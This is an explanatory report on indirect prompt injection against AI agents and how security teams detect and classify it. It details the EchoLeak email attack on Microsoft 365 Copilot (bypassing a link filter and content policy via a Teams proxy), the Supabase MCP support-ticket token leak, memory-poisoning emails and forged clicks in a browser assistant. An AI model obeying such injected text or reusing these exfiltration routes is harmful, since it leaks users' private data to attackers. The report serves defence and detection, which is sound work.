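# How security teams detect indirect prompt injection in AI agents and classify it in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

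## How text returned by a tool can take over an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a mailbox, fetch a web page or query a database. The agent reads the text or data a tool returns, called the tool output, before choosing its next step. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider writes instructions into something the agent will later read, such as an email or a support ticket, and the agent carries them out with the user's access.

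Criminals already try prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as the people who use them. Security teams need ways to detect such attacks and a shared vocabulary for recording them. MITRE and OWASP publish catalogues that supply this vocabulary. MITRE's ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI systems, and OWASP's catalogue ranks the risks in AI applications.

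### One run, step by step

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, describes the loop inside an agent. The application first gives the model a list of tools, with a note on what each one does and how to call it, and then the user's request. The model either answers or writes a message addressed to a tool. If the message is for a tool, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. All the text the model reads before a given step (system prompt, user request, earlier steps, tool outputs) is its context.

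Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the loop a compact notation. M is the language model and Tᵤ the user's task. Cᵢ is the i-th tool call, arguments included, and running it produces an output, Oᵢ = Exec(Cᵢ). After n calls the agent's final response is

R = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₙ, Oₙ))

M produces each intermediate call the same way, from a shorter list. The paper's sample task is "How many appointments do I have today?" From Tᵤ alone, M produces C₁, a calendar lookup with the argument date=20251201. If the calendar returns three entries, those entries are O₁. M then reads Tᵤ, C₁ and O₁, makes no further calls, and responds "three".

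Now suppose that one of the three entries is an invitation from a stranger, and that its description field tells AI assistants to find certain emails and forward them to an outside address. Yu and colleagues mark an injected output with a prime. For an injection at step t, the next call becomes

C′ₜ₊₁ = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, O′ₜ))

In the calendar example, t is 1 and C′₂ is a mailbox search the user never asked for. Its result joins the context as O′₂, and C′₃ sends the emails. The final response R′ may still be "three", in which case the user sees a correct answer and no sign of trouble. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues in which a prompt injection carried by an email invitation let attackers locate a target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

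The clean run and the hijacked run first differ in a stretch of text in O₁. The user, task, model and calendar program are the same in both, and nobody stole a password or altered any code. M reads O′ₜ again at every later step for as long as the application keeps it in the context, so the harmful call can come several steps after the output that caused it. For example, an agent could read a poisoned page at step 3 and misuse the mailbox at step 9.

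Injected text can also change an argument in a tool call the user wanted, without causing an extra call. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a payment to "Doctor John". The agent looks up the doctor's email address, but the returned text gives the attacker's address, so the agent calls the payment tool with the wrong address. The injected text is a false statement and hardly an instruction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, which looks for text that triggers unexpected tool calls, does not catch this case, and they know of no comprehensive benchmark for it.

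In discussions of these attacks, "tool inputs" means input that reaches the agent through its tools, which is O in the notation. It does not include the arguments that the agent passes to a tool, which belong to C.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection the attacker types to the model, whereas in an indirect one the attacker's instructions arrive in content that the model reads for a user, who is usually the victim. Google made the same distinction in an April 2026 report, contrasting a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot with a system that processes a website, email or document containing malicious instructions. In both cases, the injected text is called the payload.

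Direct prompt injection became known before the indirect form. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble made the report public that September, after others had found the flaw independently. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence into French but instead output a phrase that the sentence dictated, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the day after Goodside's posts, on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

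Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. The paper also classifies the ways to deliver a payload. An attacker can leave it on a page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, or send it directly by email. A short payload can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and an encoded payload or one inside an image can evade a filter for suspicious words.

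Attackers can also trick users into pasting a payload themselves. This blurs the distinction between direct and indirect injection, because the text arrives in the user's own message but an outsider wrote it. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity whose last line tells the model to search the user's email and forward any matches. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether the user intended that request. A filter that inspects only tool outputs would not examine the pasted article.

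### Why the model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this is the root of the problem. It points out that a database can keep the values in a query strictly apart from its commands, whereas nothing inside a language model enforces such a boundary. In 2022 Willison hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

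Developers instead rely on role tags. The application marks each stretch of text as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these roles different weight. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, and the trained model was better at resisting instructions injected into tool outputs on two benchmarks. But the ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail on an unfamiliar input in a way that a rule in the application's code would not.

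Ye and colleagues measured how weak the tags can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Next they took user messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside tool tags, where an injected command would appear. If the tags governed how the model represents text, the classifier should have labeled these messages "tool". Instead, the models represented text that sounded like a user as user text. In four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier assigned "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%.

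The same measure predicted real hijackings. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing around the command. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most user-like. Larger models may keep the roles further apart, which Ye and colleagues leave to future work.

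Even perfect recognition of roles would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. OpenAI's spec gives tool outputs "no authority" by default but allows users to delegate authority to them implicitly. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature, for example, expects it to follow the project's README file, so the agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. It has to judge whether the user would want each instruction carried out for that task, which is hard because the text may not contain the answer.

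*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer models do better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, among its safety tests for agents, Claude Opus 5 had improved most in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

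These results don't show that the problem is solved. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of a little over 2%, and the rate on the broader test was 2.0%. Organisations also run many models that are less resistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker can put the same payload in front of thousands of agents on a web page, so defenders still need to deal with attacks that succeed only one or two percent of the time.

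### Who can write to what an agent reads

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation with the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look. This is easy to do in most business systems.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
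| Email and calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address |
| Support tickets, and database rows that a form fills | Any customer, or anyone at all if the form is public |
| Documents such as CVs and invoices | The applicant, supplier or other sender |
| Document stores for retrieval | Anyone whose file ends up in the store |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often commenters and forum users |
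| Code repositories | Contributors, and the authors of any package the project uses |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool |

Some of these sources look internal but contain text written by outsiders. For example, a recruiter's agent reads CVs that candidates wrote but that are stored on the company's own file server. David C's example of the attack is a CV containing a hidden request for approval. The same problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document store and adds the results to the model's context. If an employee saves an outsider's file to the store, the outsider's words can appear in answers to colleagues who never saw the file. The survey recounts that attackers could plant text in the documentation of a code repository's dependency, causing GitHub Copilot to run shell commands during routine coding.

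Unlike the rest, tool descriptions are not tool outputs. Under OpenAI's spec, they arrive in a system or developer message, which comes before the user's request and has more authority. Many organisations now connect agents to outside tools and data sources through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a third party provides a tool, it may also write the description, which a check on O would not cover.

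The harm an injection can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rate a browser assistant that can only summarise pages as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target. David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

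### Where a security team can look

In most large organisations, the security operations centre (SOC) is the team responsible for noticing such an attack. It monitors the organisation's systems and responds to alerts. A SOC gathers logs from across the organisation in a SIEM (security information and event management) system and runs detection rules over them, such as one that raises an alert when an account logs in from two distant countries within an hour. It also uses EDR (endpoint detection and response) software, which records processes, files and connections on each computer. A hijacked agent is hard to detect with either tool because it can act through a legitimate account and an approved program.

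Security teams can detect an injection in the content (the output Oₜ) before the model reads it, in the agent's decision (the call Cₜ₊₁) before the application runs it, or in the call's effects after Exec has run.

A detector is a classifier that scores each tool output for injected instructions before the agent reads it, so it can stop an attack before it influences the model. But harmless text often resembles an attack. When Google searched the web for common injection phrases, most of the matches came from harmless pages, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can keep rewording their instructions to avoid them. If the detector is itself a language model, an attacker can target it too. Willison illustrated this in 2022 with a payload that also told the detector to report nothing wrong.

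Checking the decision means comparing the proposed call with the user's task. A search for emails to forward does not follow from a question about today's appointments, however the attacker worded the payload. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, including a method by Jia and colleagues that tests whether the agent's messages still correspond to the user's instructions. Such a check requires the task and the agent trace, which is the ordered record of each tool call in a run, with its arguments, its output and the identity used. The check must also cover the arguments, because the payment to "Doctor John" would pass if the only test were whether the user had wanted a payment.

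By the time the effects are visible, the agent has already sent an email or changed a file, and the SOC is limiting damage. The advantage of looking for effects is that SIEM and EDR may already hold the evidence, but they typically do not record why the agent acted. A mail log shows that the agent's account sent a message to an outside address, but an analyst cannot tell from the log whether the user asked for it. David C therefore advises organisations to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use and API calls, and to respond to calls that fail. Attackers will probably need several tries to get a payload right, and the failed calls may be the earliest trace they leave.

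## The EchoLeak email attack on Microsoft Copilot and why ordinary security tools missed it

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, send an employee's confidential data to an attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, before any known misuse. Aim published every step of the attack, so readers can work out what evidence each of an organisation's usual security tools would have had.

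### How an unopened email reached the model

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim, describes the attack. Copilot is a RAG system that searches the employee's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats for each question. Outsiders can't talk to Copilot, but they can email the employee, and Copilot can retrieve that email even if the employee has never opened it.

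The attacker then has to wait for a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind usually turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for passages with similar meanings, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would be retrieved only for questions on that subject, so Aim wrote a long one that the system would split into passages, and presented each passage as guidance on a different everyday office topic. In Aim's tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate, and Aim did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked.

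Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, put the same aim into a formula, for attacks on the memories an agent stores. If p is the payload, T a set of questions the user is likely to ask, and E the model that produces the vectors, the attacker wants a high value of

Score(p, T, E) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ)), summed over the questions qᵢ in T

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common, so the score is the payload's average closeness to the expected questions. An attacker can calculate the score without access to the victim's system and only has to guess what office workers ask about. Torres and colleagues suggest basing the guess on a public archive of business email.

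Microsoft runs a classifier meant to stop injected prompts before they reach Copilot's model, but Aim's email got past it. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of good examples of real attacks to train such classifiers on.

Once a passage from the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to the most sensitive information in the rest of the context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted outsider makes the model draw on trusted internal data without the user's consent. The attacker could get anything in the context at that moment, including the conversation so far, the files and messages that the search had fetched, and details that Copilot loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This would be less than the whole mailbox, and what leaked would depend on what the employee asked.

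### How the data left

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so Aim's researchers had it write the stolen data into a web address in its answer. When anyone visits such an address on an attacker's server, the server records the full address, including the data.

Aim's earliest version used a link that the employee had to click. Copilot removes links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. Aim then replaced the link with an image, since browsers load images without a click. The browser blocked the image because Copilot's page allows images only from an approved list of domains. So the researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, had no such condition.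 The browser requested an image from the Teams service, which passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

The email also kept Copilot from citing it as a source. At most, the employee would have noticed a broken image.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI application to need no action from the victim. Willison treats it as an extension of a familiar attack, having already seen attackers' instructions turn private data into a link in a dozen or so products. Both can be right, since most of the parts were old but Aim found a way to make them work without the victim clicking anything.

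### The fix, and whether anyone came to harm

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from public documents. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, the first repairs followed in April, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, and Aim released its account the same day.

The exploitDog vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It reproduces the advisory, in which Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers have nothing to install, and that nobody had exploited it. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. That confirmation rests on Microsoft's own checks, which customers would have struggled to repeat because the attack left so little in the records they keep.

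Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. This blocks the route EchoLeak used but does not change how the model treats an instruction that arrives by email.

### What the ordinary controls would have had to go on

Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral tested a customer's own security tools against the email, so the only basis for judging how those tools would have performed is what each one inspects.

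An email gateway checks incoming mail for forged senders, phishing links and malicious attachments. Aim's email had no phishing links or malware, as TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* pointed out. It presumably contained the web address that Copilot was to write, but that address was on a Microsoft domain. Checks on the sender would not have helped either, since the attack worked from any email account. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that this is true of email attacks on agents generally. The standard checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, establish whether a message is allowed to use a domain's name, so an attacker can pass them by using a domain they own. The interfaces agents use to read mail also tend to return the sender, subject and body without the raw authentication data, so an agent may be unable to take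 a doubtful result into account.

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website for signs of an attack, such as fragments of database commands. EchoLeak's payload came by email, not in a web request. The request that set off the attack was an employee's ordinary question, and it went to Microsoft's servers, where a customer cannot install a firewall. Even if the payload had come through a support form on the customer's own website, the firewall would have found English sentences, which is what people normally type into support forms.

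Static testing tools scan source code for known mistakes, such as a value from a web form that flows unchecked into a database command. In an assistant like Copilot, text from outsiders flows into the prompt because the product is meant to summarise and search that text. A tool could flag this flow, but a programmer could not fix it by correcting a line of code.

Dynamic testing means sending trial inputs to a running application and watching how it responds. The inputs can include injected prompts, but the result depends heavily on their wording. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant false memories by email in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4. Five kinds of hand-written attack failed in all 56 test cases, so a tester with a list of well-known attack phrases would have passed the agent as safe. But emails written by a model that the team had trained for the purpose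 succeeded in 87.5% of the same cases when the agent was checking mail by itself in the background.

Code testing could still have helped against EchoLeak, because parts of the attack relied on conventional bugs. The link filter missed a valid way of writing a link. The Teams service fetched an outside address supplied by a stranger, which Reddy and Gujral class as server-side request forgery, a long-recognised flaw in web applications. No faulty line of code caused the injection itself, but fixing either bug in advance would have prevented the version of the attack that needed no action from the employee.

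Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive material leaving an organisation, such as card numbers in an email or a confidential document in an upload. EchoLeak sent data out inside the address of an image, in an encrypted request to a Microsoft service that the company's staff probably use all day. Software that decrypts and scans web traffic might recognise a card number there, but it would be less likely to catch a few words about a planned merger. Reddy and Gujral expect monitoring of outgoing traffic to fail against the no-click version.

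DLP rules can also restrict what Copilot reads. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft offers tags that stop Copilot from processing external emails, and another feature that keeps it out of emails with sensitivity labels. Used strictly, the tags would have kept Aim's email out of Copilot's context, but they also make the assistant less useful, since much of an office worker's email comes from outside the organisation. Ravia had written that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack, so organisations may not have had this defence in early 2025.

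Access logs record which account opened which file, and when. Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so the logs would have shown permitted reads moments after the employee asked a question. The attack involved no stolen password, login from an unfamiliar country, or run of refused requests. EDR would have recorded little more than a browser running normally. Reddy and Gujral, like David C, recommend logging the model's prompts so that an investigator could trace an odd answer back to the email behind it.

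The browser's content policy, a list of approved domains that Copilot's page sends to the browser, came closest to stopping the attack. It blocked the image when the address pointed directly to an outside server. But the list, which Ravia prints, has more than two dozen entries, and several cover every subdomain of a large service. One covers all of SharePoint, where an attacker can set up a site like any other customer. The browser checks the domain against the list but cannot determine who controls a page there or whether the server will forward the request elsewhere.

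### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Firewalls and code scanners do much better against SQL injection, an older attack with a similar name. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command of the form "find the customer named '…'". A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own closes the name early, and the database runs the rest. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and supplying the name separately. The command's structure is fixed before the database handles the name, so the database uses whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up.

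David C of the National Cyber Security Centre has noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection is the same sort of problem as SQL injection, and he considers this assumption dangerous. Preventing SQL injection depends on completing the command before the data arrives, which isn't possible with a language model because it processes both as one sequence of tokens.

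Checking the input doesn't solve the problem either. A program can verify that a date field contains a date, but Reddy and Gujral note that natural language is too flexible and unstructured for a comparable test. A manager's routine request to gather the files on a project can have the same wording as a stranger's attack.

Official records still group the two problems together. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists EchoLeak under "command injection", the general class for input that an application mistakes for part of a command. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) uses the same class for a different flaw, described as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command. That description fits the quotation mark in the SQL example, but EchoLeak's email steered the model with ordinary sentences, which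 filtering out special characters would not have made safe. Microsoft's description leaves open whether injected text caused the 2026 flaw. An analyst who filters vulnerability records by class will therefore find prompt injections mixed in with flaws that need different repairs.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without their developers dealing with the risk. It took a decade of data leaks to produce safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears that companies adding AI to most of their applications will go through a similar wave of breaches, and that this time there may be no complete fix.

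David C prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The comparison fits EchoLeak closely because the attacker could not read internal files but Copilot could, and an email was enough to make Copilot use that access for the attacker. The usual fix is to make the program check who it is acting for. David C doubts that anyone can make a language model do this reliably, and instead advises designers to limit what the model can do.

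David C quotes a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal files as soon as a stranger's email entered the context. It also couldn't have compared a supplier's email with the company's contract, which is the kind of job people buy it for.

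### What general controls still stop

Even so, a security team can prevent a leak without recognising the injection. According to Willison, this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Limiting outgoing connections restricts the third, and works the same way whatever the email contains.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak. They expect three network measures to block the no-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content policy, and a proxy that loads only images the organisation has signed. They expect human approval to block it too, if it is required whenever outside content is involved. Tagging outsiders' text in the prompt should help against the injection but not stop the leak. They ran no experiments, and the comparison is inconsistent in places. They rate using only internal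 sources by default as failing against the no-click leak, but write elsewhere that if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, "EchoLeak fails by design". The second view is more convincing, because a payload has no effect if it never enters the context.

Copilot's content policy blocked the direct route and forced Aim to look for a way around it. A shorter list of allowed destinations, without services that fetch URLs for anyone, would have stopped the no-click version too. This is a strong argument for keeping such lists short and checking what the services on them can do. But limiting destinations only stops data from going somewhere new. It would not help if a hijacked agent shared a folder with the attacker through the company's usual file-sharing service, or sent a payment to the wrong account through its usual bank.

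### The attacks of July 2026

A year after Microsoft's fix, researchers were still successfully attacking agents that read email. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that different teams published over about ten days in July, and attributes them all to one flaw. But only one of the attacks, in which an email plants a false memory, is an indirect prompt injection. The others involve forged clicks, poisoned model weights, and changes to the connectors that link agents with outside services.

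The forged clicks affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The security firm Manifold Security found that the assistant waits for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but does not check that a person made the click. Another browser extension can fake the click with six lines of code and set the assistant to reading the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an approval box still appears in the default mode, but the task runs without notice if the user has turned on "Act without asking". The flaw is a missing check in the code, which a reviewer could have spotted and a programmer can add. The attack shows how valuable an agent's access is to an intruder, but it does not test whether models can resist injected text.

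Demonstrations by the security firm Zenity the following month are closer to EchoLeak. Notebookcheck reported that one prepared email, plus a user's request to summarise the inbox, was enough to make Claude in Chrome leak the contents of the user's Gmail account and share their entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over accounts on other services. The attack worked even in the mode in which the assistant asks before acting, so the approval box that can stop a forged click is not a dependable defence against injection. A list of permitted destinations would not catch the Drive sharing, because the files never have to leave Google.

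In attacks on memory, the harm comes later than the injection. Torres and colleagues give the example of an email that claims a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The email contains a false statement but no command, much like the false payment details for "Doctor John". Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored the planted text in about 98% of tests and acted on it in about 60%. The 60% figure is the better guide to the danger, since agents with long-term memory tend to record every interaction.

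Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, revealed nothing about it in its reply, and behaved differently because of it in a later session. On an agent built with Claude Sonnet 4.6, their trained emails succeeded in 71.4% of cases when the agent checked mail in the background and 48.2% when a user had asked it to. They left out Anthropic's larger Opus models because of the cost, so the results don't show how the most resistant models would do. *Bad Memory* (2026), another July paper on the subject, found that success varied substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals, so these rates may not hold for a different agent.

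In the same experiments, a simple partial defence was to have the user's request for an email summary also ask the agent to list what it had checked and done. This cut the rate of complete success against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply usually revealed the attack, so the user could act on it. With Sonnet 4.6, the complete success rate only halved, to 23.2%. During a background check, there may be no user reading the reply, so someone else would have to look for the change in the agent's memory.

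## The Supabase support-ticket attack and the agent logs needed to detect it

EchoLeak sent stolen data to an outside server, so a strict list of permitted destinations could have blocked the transfer. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack that didn't need to move data out of the victim's database. The attacker filed a support ticket, and when a developer's AI agent read it, the agent copied secret tokens into a message on that ticket, where the attacker could read them.

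### How a ticket reached the secret tokens

Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describes a sample customer support system that General Analysis built on Supabase, which provides databases for app developers. Customers file tickets through a website and can see only their own, while support staff see the tickets assigned to them or their team. The database enforces these limits through row-level security (RLS), a set of rules for which rows of a table each account may read or change.

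The system's developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that gives the agent tools for tasks such as running SQL commands. According to General Analysis, quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), the connection uses a database account called service_role, which is exempt from row-level security (RLS). The agent can therefore read tables that customers and support staff cannot, including integration_tokens, which holds secret keys for connecting to other services.

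The attacker's ticket contained text telling the Cursor agent to read the integration_tokens table and post the contents in the ticket. Nothing happened until a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. In Yu and colleagues' notation, C₁ fetched the tickets and O′₁ contained the payload. The agent then made two calls the developer had not asked for. C′₂ read integration_tokens, and C′₃ inserted the contents into support_messages, which holds the messages customers see on their tickets. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, by the developer of a tool for restricting agents, adds that the attacker could copy the tokens and then delete the message.

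In a Hacker News thread that July, a Supabase engineer said the company had started wrapping query results a few weeks earlier in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer said the published attacks had then stopped working, even on weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. By September the company was more cautious. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the wrapping and experiments with classifiers reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and advises developers never to connect an agent to production data. It also says there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

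Supabase objected to the claim that its MCP server bypasses RLS. It wrote that the rules "remain fully enforced", though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database applied its rules correctly but those rules did not restrict the account the agent was using.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave that name to the three capabilities that such a theft needs: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Most such attacks on MCP users depend on someone connecting several servers that together supply all three. Commenting on the Supabase case three weeks later, Willison observed that Supabase's server, like GitHub's before it, could supply all three alone.

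Supabase credits Willison with the idea but restates it "in technical terms" as a model that can interpret natural language, tools it can call autonomously, and access to private data. Nearly every business agent has all three, so this version doesn't help much in identifying dangerous sessions. Willison's conditions are narrower, and an application can log an event for each: the agent read an outsider's text, read private data, or wrote somewhere an outsider can see.

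Removing one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Supabase's server has a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from posting the tokens, and by July 2026 Supabase was recommending it as the default. But a read-only agent can still load private data into its context and leak it if it has a tool for sending email or fetching web pages.

Tansive's developer replayed the attack with different table permissions for different jobs. An app developer's agent could read tickets but not tokens. An agent working for a DevOps engineer, who manages the running systems, could read tokens but not the tables containing customers' text. Tansive rejected the token query in the app developer's session. The developer was testing their own tool and tried only one attack, but the result follows from the permissions and does not depend on the payload's wording. The developer acknowledges that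 ordinary database accounts could enforce the same split.

### Why no single query looked wrong

The agent ran three SQL commands, which selected the latest tickets, selected the rows of integration_tokens, and inserted a row into support_messages. All three were valid, and service_role had permission to run them. Parameterised queries would not have prevented the attack, because the model wrote the commands itself.

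A developer might run any of these commands during normal work, for example to look up the token for a broken integration or to post a support reply. A database log would show three successful commands from an account that regularly runs such commands. A SIEM rule would have no failed login or refused query to match, and EDR on the developer's computer would have recorded little more than Cursor connecting to Supabase.

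The third command wrote secret keys into a table that customers can read, so a scanner that recognises the format of the keys could catch it. The scanner would probably miss the keys if the payload told the agent to reverse or encode them. The attacker would find it harder to disguise the order of events, in which the agent read an outsider's text, fetched secrets, and then wrote to a place where that outsider could read them.

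The same pattern appears in attacks on other products. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which MITRE still updates, includes a June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks in which an outsider submitted a Jira Service Management support ticket containing instructions to an agent that worked with an employee's internal access. In another case, Zenity emailed a customer service agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the agent retrieved private customer records and sent them out with its own email tool. Microsoft has blocked the prompts Zenity used, but MITRE warns that others may still work.

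### What each record in the trace should contain

Supabase advises developers to monitor and log all MCP queries. Those logs would record the three commands, but not the ticket that caused the last two or the developer's request. To connect the events, a SOC needs a timestamped record of every tool call with the fields below. The examples describe C′₃, the call that posted the tokens.

| Field | Example from the attack | OpenTelemetry | MITRE's AML.M0024 |
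|---|---|---|---|
| Session | An ID shared by all three calls | Conversation ID, on the record of the whole run | Not mentioned |
| User | The developer who asked for the tickets | No field on a tool call | Not mentioned |
| Agent identity | Cursor's agent, connected as service_role | Agent ID, name and version, on the record of the whole run | Included |
| Tool | The tool that runs SQL | Tool name | Included |
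| Arguments | The command that inserted the message | Optional | Covered by "tool use" |
| Output, or a hash of it | Confirmation that the row was added | Optional | Covered by model inputs |
| Provenance label | Generated by the database | No field | Not mentioned |
| Destination | A ticket that its customer can read | No field | Not mentioned |

The agent's identity needs to include both the software and the account it used. If every developer's agent connects as service_role, an analyst can't tell from the account name alone whose session to look at. The hash in the output field is a short value computed from the text, so identical texts have the same hash.

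OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs produce as they run, which many monitoring products can read. A span is the record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool call, with the tool's name and an ID for the call. The span includes the arguments and the result only if a developer opts in. By default, the spans from the Supabase attack would show that the agent used its SQL tool three times, but not what it read or wrote.

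OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the session and the agent's identity on the span for the agent's whole run, so the logging software has to copy them onto each tool call, or the SIEM has to join each tool call to that span. Its data source field identifies a particular database or document collection but does not record who can write to it. The server address is the AI service's, so it would not show where a tool sent data.

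Companies can extend the standard to record what it lacks. Microsoft's extension records details of the user and the agent, and the decision of each security check on a call. The standard is still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved the AI fields to a separate project, and in August 2026 the software company TrueFoundry reported that the fields were still in development. A detection rule built on the current field names may therefore stop working after an update, without any error to alert the SOC.

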